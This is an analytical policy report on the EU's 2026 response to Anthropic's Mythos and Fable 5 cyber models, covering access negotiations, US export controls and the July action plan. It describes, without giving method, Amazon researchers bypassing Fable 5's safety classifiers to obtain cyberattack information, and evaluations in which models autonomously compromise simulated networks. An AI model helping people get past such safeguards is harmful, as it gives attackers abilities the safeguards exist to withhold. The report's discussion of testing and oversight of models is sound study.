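The Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was talking to Anthropic. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the company had committed to the Code of Practice and so had to assess and reduce risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). Under this reading, a provider could not avoid its duties by keeping a model out of Europe, although the Commission could not yet enforce those duties.

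Anthropic was not entirely free to decide either. At the end of April, an unnamed US official said the White House opposed giving Mythos to roughly 70 more companies and organisations (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Officials cited security concerns. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported a shortage of computing power as a reason, but Anthropic said that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The US National Security Agency was already using the model.

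European finance ministers wanted access for their banks, which run a lot of old software and are closely connected to one another. After a meeting on 4 May, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the eurozone's finance ministers, said Europe had to find ways to talk to the United States about such technologies, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

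On 6 May, the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Members of several groups told the Commission that EU rules were inadequate. Leïla Chaibi of The Left doubted that the rules could deal with open-source models of similar ability, which she thought could appear within six to twelve months. Despina Spanou, a deputy head of the Commission's digital department, replied that the rules were designed for future technology and that governments now had to implement them properly (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). ENISA's Hans de Vries said that companies were already fixing their software with less sophisticated models, and he expected a few painful years followed by better security.

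OpenAI saw an opportunity, and on 7 May it began a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders (OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026)). On 11 May OpenAI executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, publicly offered to work with EU institutions, governments and companies. The next day, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that OpenAI was sharing the model with the AI Office. The Commission said only that talks were continuing. Some European companies, including Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA, already had access to the standard GPT-5.5, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*.

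Regnier said that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. Schaefer and others described the outcome as a refusal, but Statement's *Brussels Negotiates AI Access with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the talks had not yet covered access. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. AISI, unlike the AI Office, had a track record.

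How much Europe lost by waiting depends on what it wanted the model for. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the first version of Mythos Preview, and did better on some shorter tasks (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)). A company that wanted to scan its own code could therefore get much of the benefit from OpenAI's model, but an authority had to test Mythos itself to learn what a criminal could do with it.

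### The debate of 19 May and the first mention of a plan

The liberal group Renew Europe brought the subject to the full Parliament on 19 May. It asked for a European strategy on AI and cybersecurity, faster implementation of NIS2 and a European language model (Aziz-Rohlje (2026), in *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*). The centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D and The Left also called for a dedicated strategy.

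They had different strategies in mind. Aura Salla of the EPP wanted Europe to favour its own companies and do business with American ones only on a reciprocal basis. Bart Groothuis of Renew, who had negotiated NIS2 for the Parliament, wanted to turn ENISA into a task force for AI cybersecurity and certify AI security tools so that companies would know which to trust. Elena Kountoura of The Left said that models capable of cyberattacks should not be freely accessible without supervision. Markéta Gregorová of the Greens wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", Agence Europe reported.

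Groups further to the right agreed that Europe had fallen behind, but many of their members blamed regulation and preferred national capabilities to new EU bodies, according to The European Conservative's *Europe’s Cyber Wake-Up*.

Groothuis thought Europe had a few months at most to build its own systems. That was enough time to write guidance or help hospitals install patches, but hardly enough to train a model that could compete with Mythos. Europe would therefore need American models for some time even if it began building its own immediately, so demanding access was compatible with demanding independence.

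Virkkunen told the Parliament that existing laws provided the necessary framework and tools. She then promised that in the coming weeks she would present "a list of actions" to bring together European expertise in AI and cybersecurity. This appears to be the first time the Commission publicly announced what became the action plan. Two weeks earlier, at the committee hearing, its officials had spoken only of implementing and clarifying existing law. The European Conservative reported that the Commission would present a cybersecurity strategy before the end of the summer.

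Virkkunen said the Commission would consider doing more if necessary, but she did not promise a new law. Her list was separate from the Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June.

### The offer to ENISA

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access. One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that any final decision would probably need the US government's approval. Another said Anthropic was urgently trying to expand access in Europe. Both spoke anonymously, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to Anthropic and how much to the White House.

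Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency to do so (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). On 2 June, the company announced about 150 new members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked closely with the US government beforehand, which suggests that the White House had dropped at least some of its objections.

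The Commission reacted cautiously. Regnier welcomed "the latest developments on potential future access" (Reuters, 2026). *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* (Pisonero Hernández) cites an ENISA source who said that nothing was confirmed.

Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, and the EU still had to set up a framework for using the model securely. Neither side explained publicly what was missing. The framework would presumably have to cover who could log in and how ENISA would store its results. AISI had been testing such models for years, but ENISA had to make these arrangements during the talks.

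The offer also did not settle whether the AI Office could test the model, or which of its staff would do so. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in early June, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people working on it.

ENISA was still waiting for access on 12 June, when the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

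## 12 June to 1 July 2026: the United States blocks and restores access

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still find nothing dangerous.

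The public release therefore depended on the safeguards. Within three days, the US government had lost confidence in them.

### The order of 12 June

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials about Fable 5. According to press reports compiled in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to give cyberattack information it was supposed to withhold. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown.

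Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. White House officials said they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then. Most of both accounts would fit with hours of argument followed by a short ultimatum.

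At 5:21 pm on Friday in Washington (11:21 pm in Brussels), Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

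The order restricted all use of the models abroad and use by foreigners inside the United States. Americans in the country could in principle have kept access to both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Suppose two of the thirty engineers at a Chicago software company are French citizens on work visas, and all thirty use a programming tool that sends their requests to Fable 5 through a single company account. Anthropic cannot tell which engineer typed a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses about this kind of indirect access, including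 through automated tools that switch to the latest model without anyone choosing it.

Anthropic's other models stayed online. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early Glasswing members, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

### How using a model can count as an export

US export controls cover technology shared in conversation or on a screen, as well as goods that cross a border. If an engineer in California shows a French colleague there the source code of a controlled program, the law can treat this as an export to France. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or permanent residents.

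The Commerce Department usually publishes the list of items that need a licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told Congress in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)).

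Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing that outcome. But it knew of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country, which includes users unlikely to be acting for Chinese military intelligence, such as a Danish hospital.

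It is also doubtful that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export, because the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and the user gets only an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and businesses still rely on those opinions. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

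The government has two possible answers. One is that access could gradually give away the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts the finished, machine-readable version of a program even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

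The better answer is that some of the model's output may itself be an export. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that a response containing a working exploit might therefore count as an export. That would justify controlling dangerous responses, but to justify also blocking a Belgian student's essay, the government would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably separate the two.

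Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Amazon's warning, a Korean carrier and the NSA

The claimed bypass of the safeguards is the best-supported reason for the order. An administration official gave this reason to Axios on the day of the order. *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, published by Axios, first reported the letter. Sacks gave the same reason publicly and described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic also accepts that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

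Semafor added that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Its sources were anonymous, and it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes such assessments.

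The administration was also worried about a South Korean company. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access to Mythos. According to Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, the *Washington Post* reported that officials at one point considered export controls because some entities on the list had suspected links to China. *Wired* later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. The White House asked Anthropic to remove it, and Anthropic did so immediately.

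The case against SK Telecom looks weak. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that the company had seven employees in China and earned about 1.9 million dollars there in 2024. The suspicion apparently came from the wider interests of its parent, SK Group, although SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received access at the same time. SK Telecom denied having ties to China. It had already lost access by 12 June, so this dispute can't explain the order by itself. But the dispute may have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's choice of users, which would help explain why they did not exempt allies.

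The third reported reason is a test at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". Euronews (2026) and Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* both present the test as a cause of the controls.

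Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models when he described an exercise in which the NSA attacked its own networks. The quotation spread after *The Economist* printed it. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned readers not to take it literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. He regretted leaving out these caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

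The test may still have influenced the decision. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That would make sense if officials had just learned how easily the model could get into those systems. But Sacks did not rely on the test when he defended the decision, and the order interrupted the NSA's own use of Mythos 5.

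Some observers suspected that the export controls were politically motivated. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, but Sacks denied that they were connected to the dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the government was persecuting Anthropic or was simply extreme about national security.

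### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought that smaller gaps were unavoidable, and that no company could release a new model if one such gap were enough to justify a recall.

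The company did not object to government power over releases as such. It wanted a process laid down in law, with clear technical standards.

On 30 June, Anthropic published more detail. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic then gave the same flaw to eight less capable models, and all eight could write such code. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and considered them extraordinarily strong.

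If that account of CAISI's view is accurate, it fits badly with Kessler's testimony that the order was based on the government's own assessment. However, Anthropic chose the tests and described the results itself. Comparing the models' outputs also cannot rule out that the same bypass would have worked for something worse. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but officials with one day to decide could reasonably have been unsure.

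About 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, sided with the company in an open letter. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift the controls.

### A partial release, and limits on OpenAI

Senior Anthropic staff flew to Washington on the first weekend. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

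On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it.

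Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those two weeks, a European organisation that wanted Mythos 5 had needed a US government licence, and now it could also see American competitors using the model without one.

The same day, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its three new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for this and approved the partners, but no export order was involved. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. It also said such reviews should not become the normal way to release a model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

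This weakened OpenAI's position as Europe's most obvious alternative. OpenAI had offered its own cybersecurity model in May, when the Commission could not get access to Mythos. Now the US government was also influencing who could use OpenAI's newest models, without issuing any order that a customer could challenge in court.

An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary scheme for such reviews. Developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with it on which trusted users would get early access. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the scheme. Companies that saw a competitor lose its best model overnight may feel pressure to take part.

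### The lifting of the controls on 30 June

Late on Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that the two models no longer needed an export licence. The controls had lasted 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

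Anthropic describes its commitments in more detail:

- Before it broadly releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, US government testers get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It tells the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the safeguards it builds in response.
- It provides computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
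- It works with the government and competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Much of this built on almost two years of cooperation. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find out about. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first two criteria.

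Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, American and international. Euronews reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access to Mythos, and in September the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5.

### What Europe lost in June

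European customers lost Fable 5 on the same night as everyone else. The model was three days old, so probably few had come to depend on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8. Companies looking for flaws in their own software lost even less, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of that work. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model, but a hospital could presumably return to the tools it had used the week before.

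ENISA, which had been waiting to join Project Glasswing since the end of May, learned that it would not get access. The reason is not entirely clear, because Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not obviously prevent Anthropic from offering ENISA the older Mythos Preview, which some American companies were still using. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who kept the preview.

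Britain's AISI also lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow. So for some weeks the order cut off both AISI, whose tests European authorities had been relying on, and the European agency that was about to examine the model.

In its first response, on Sunday 14 June, the Commission said it was assessing the practical effects on European users and warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen was more direct the next day, saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and that the episode underlined its need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). She called for the swift adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology and for cooperation on powerful new models.

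National politicians used stronger language. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, spoke of a "wake-up call".

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, objected to this reading in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). He argued that the order might have been justified or disproportionate, but that nobody should take it for a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The events mostly support him. The order treated French citizens in Paris and Chicago alike, and it ended up cutting off Americans too. But the US government's motives matter little to a European bank planning for the loss of a supplier. The first exceptions, which the government began to make on 26 June, were for American organisations.

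### Did the block cause the action plan?

The Commission adopted the plan on 7 July, a week after the controls ended, and much of the coverage linked the plan to the controls. The Record described the plan as following the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The German Marshall Fund wrote that the suspension had confirmed Europe's worries and given Brussels a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty.

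Pressure for a European strategy began before Lutnick's letter, so the simplest version of the claim cannot be right. Members of the European Parliament demanded urgent action on 6 May. On 19 May, more than three weeks before the letter, four political groups called for a European strategy, and Virkkunen promised a list of actions within weeks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law dates the pressure to the launch of Mythos in April, and member states were among those applying it.

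Europeans were already worried about dependence before the block. In the press release for the May debate, Renew Europe called Europe a "digital colony" and asked for less reliance on foreign cloud services, AI and chips (Aziz-Rohlje). The plan's section about European models draws heavily on the Tech Sovereignty Package, which came out on 3 June, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

Most of the plan would make equal sense without the block. Hospitals would still need to install patches faster, and volunteers who maintain open-source software would still need help. The plan's complaint that AI providers do not explain how they choose their users applies to the situation in April and May, before the block. Virkkunen opened her remarks at the launch by talking about how quickly AI can create exploits.

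Two passages fit the events of June much better. In the chapter on access, the European Commission calls for contingency measures in case access is "restricted or withdrawn by a provider or a third-country authority". Until June, Europeans had mainly complained that they could not get access. They knew that a foreign government could keep them out, because the White House had opposed a wider release in April. But a plan for withdrawn access would have seemed rather theoretical in May, because no government had yet taken away a commercial model that the public was already using.

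In the other passage, on European frontier models, the Commission writes that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of foreign systems that "others can suddenly switch off". The plan names neither Anthropic nor the United States, but readers in July would have recognised the reference. The Commission uses this warning to support a request for hundreds of billions of euros in investment, mostly private, which was easier to make three weeks after the United States blocked access.

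Only earlier drafts could show whether the Commission added these passages after 12 June or just sharpened them. Most likely, the Commission was already preparing a plan, and the block made it more urgent, added loss of access to the risks to prepare for, and strengthened the case for European models.

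## The July plan: evaluating AI models before release

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, the EU had no testing body of its own that could check either account. The European Commission acknowledges in the plan that most of the leading organisations that test other companies' models before release are based outside the EU, and Key Action 1 aims to change this.

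The Commission promises to support "an EU evaluation capacity for AI models that must include cybersecurity", starting with a call for organisations to set it up. The plan gives the date as 2027, and Virkkunen said at the launch that the aim was to have it running by then. "Capacity" could mean a new institute or a group of existing companies and laboratories, and the plan includes no budget, staff number or location.

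### Who would test, and who would see the results

Suppose an American company is about to release a model with strong hacking skills. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it normally needs an outside test, which the European evaluator could carry out. The evaluator would measure what the model can do and whether its safeguards prevent misuse. The company would then use the results to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

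The AI Office would get the results indirectly, attached to the company's own report on the model. If the results did not match the report, the office could investigate further.

The Commission also expects the evaluator to produce early warnings about biotechnology as well as cybersecurity, but it does not say who would receive them. A warning that went only to the company that developed the model would not help a hospital prepare. But companies might be reluctant to work with an evaluator that shared its findings widely.

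The Commission says in a footnote that the evaluator will not be a conformity assessment body. In EU product law, such a body checks whether a product meets the legal requirements. A pacemaker manufacturer, for instance, needs a certificate from one before selling its pacemakers in the EU. The European evaluator could not issue such a certificate for an AI model. A favorable report would support a company's claim that it complies with the AI Act, but the AI Office could still disagree, and an unfavorable report would not by itself stop a release. The evaluator's work is also separate from the testing platform in Key Action 3.

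The AI Office has hired other help for its own investigations. In November 2026, the French consulting company Capgemini (2026) announced that the office had chosen it to lead a consortium with the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The consortium will study how attackers could use AI, develop evaluation tools and test models on request. The tender has a 2025 reference number, so the Commission had started the tender process before it wrote the action plan.

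*Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) suggests that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy powerful models in the EU. Such audits would probably require a new law, since the tasks Capgemini lists only help the AI Office enforce the existing one. Capgemini also sells AI services to businesses. The Commission would have to consider any recent contracts with the models' providers before appointing Capgemini staff for a formal evaluation.

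### Criteria for evaluators

An outside test is of little use if the company can choose a friendly or incompetent tester. The Commission therefore promises in the plan to propose criteria for third-party evaluators, but it does not list the proposal among the key actions or give a date.

The AI Office had already begun this work. On 12 June, it invited experts to a workshop on the subject through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). It sought people with a record of serious evaluations or influential writing about them. Its examples of serious evaluations included uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without a model's help, and white-box evaluations, in which testers can examine a model's inner workings.

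Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop online on 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office proposed to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should know the relevant field, such as cybersecurity, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly liked the proposal but suggested that the office clarify how it would score financial and management independence.

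Financial independence is hard to define because AI companies often pay for the tests. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one company has a reason to judge that company's models leniently. But only a few companies make the most advanced models, and an evaluator that refused their money might get little practice on unreleased ones. Public funding could ease this problem for a European evaluator, if the call provides enough.

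The AI Office published its views on 21 October and said they might still change. The criteria apply to evaluators that a provider engages, but not to the scientific panel or the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

Strict criteria could also backfire, because the fewer evaluators qualify, the more often companies can use the Code's exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. A well-qualified European evaluator with enough staff would make that exception harder to use.

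### What a cyber evaluation consists of

Testers often begin with capture-the-flag tasks, hacking puzzles in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text, called the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or does not. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks include breaking encryption, attacking websites and working out how a program works without seeing its source code.

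OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on expert-level tasks 71.4 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. AISI had reported 73 percent for Mythos Preview at the same level in April, so the small gap between the two models probably means little. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task.

A real attack requires many such skills in the right order. Evaluators test this ability in cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to take over after getting initial access. AISI estimates that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a human about 20 hours. Counting completed steps lets evaluators measure partial success. The first version of Mythos Preview usually failed to finish the attack, but it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

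The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately planted a route for the attacker in its range The Last Ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not plan. AISI developed its harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

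GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

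The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But the evaluators called their results "a floor, not a ceiling" (Euronews, *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours*, 2026). In response, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

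AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure what a model is capable of, but it doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from the public version. To measure that, testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. They need to record whether they succeeded, how much effort it took and what they gained. The June dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about how much an attacker would gain.

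The European evaluator would need to do both kinds of test. Even excellent safeguards offer no protection once someone steals the model's weights, and users of an open model can often remove its safeguards.

A European evaluator would also have to keep building new ranges. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and by December two models were solving a much harder range, Zero Energy, every time. That range is already too easy to show which of the two is better. If the evaluator opened in 2027 with ranges like these, it would learn little about that year's strongest models. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and a European evaluator would probably need such ranges from the start.

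### Whether the rules apply before release

Virkkunen said at the launch that the AI Act requires advanced models to be evaluated, and their safeguards carefully assessed, before they reach the EU market. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary on its website, also describes evaluation before release as in line with the Act. Technology companies dispute that the rules apply before a model is released, according to Bertuzzi.

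The Act supports the Commission in several places. The duties in Article 55 cover risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the condition for high-impact capabilities, which can happen before training ends. Most directly, Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain what the law is for, says that providers should evaluate their models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

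The companies can answer that recitals are not binding and that the Act's definitions suggest their duties begin only at release. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, so a company that has not yet released a model is arguably not its provider. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release.

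For most models, the disagreement makes little difference to the company's work. Under either reading, the company has to comply once it releases a model in the EU, and it could hardly do so without testing the model first. The companies that signed the Code have also accepted a safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute describes as focusing on assessments before release.

The disagreement matters more for what the AI Office can do. Suppose the office hears in February that a company will release a model in March that can take over corporate networks. If the Commission is right, the office can demand access and test the model in February. If the companies are right, it has to wait until March, when criminals may also be able to use the model. The Commission's new power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases would also be of little use against a new model if a company could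 not break the Act before release.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a test is most useful while the company can still change its plans, but the companies' reading is closer to the Act's definitions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even if the Commission wins, companies will not need its permission to release a model. The Act requires the provider to evaluate the model but does not require the AI Office to approve the result. Recital 114 also allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company outside the Code could argue that testing by its own staff was enough.

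### Models used only inside a company

A company might use its strongest model only for its own programming and research and never release it. Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service offered to others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, because of the harm they could do.

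The Commission could rely on that last sentence. The company would reply that a recital cannot extend the Act to a model that nobody has placed on the EU market. This argument looks stronger for an internal model than for one awaiting release, especially if the company and its computers are in the United States. It gets weaker if the internal model is essential to a service that Europeans use, such as by checking every answer a public chatbot gives.

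In April, the Commission's spokesman avoided this problem by pointing to Anthropic's commitment to the Code. If the companies' reading of the Act is right, a company that has not signed the Code could avoid European evaluation for as long as it kept a model to itself.

The AI Office has begun to look for ways to examine such models. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited proposals for embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work at an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. It asked whether these experts should see models that the company uses only internally, logs of how staff use them, and records of incidents. It also asked what the experts could publish, when the company could redact it, and whether experts should rotate or observe a cooling-off period to stay independent.

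The AI Office will discuss the answers at a workshop in January 2027. It did not claim in the call that the Act requires companies to give these evaluators access, so for now, access to internal models may depend largely on what companies agree to.

### Why AI companies prefer the British institute

Bertuzzi reports that leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have favoured evaluations by AISI because it has no regulatory power. A company can show AISI an unfinished model and learn its weaknesses without handing evidence to an authority that could fine it. AISI has also tracked AI hacking abilities since 2023 and can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's knowledge of real attacks.

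Companies that signed the Code presumably also have to include AISI's evaluation in the report they send to the AI Office, if they have a copy. Having AISI evaluate a model in London therefore gives them less protection from the office than it seems to.

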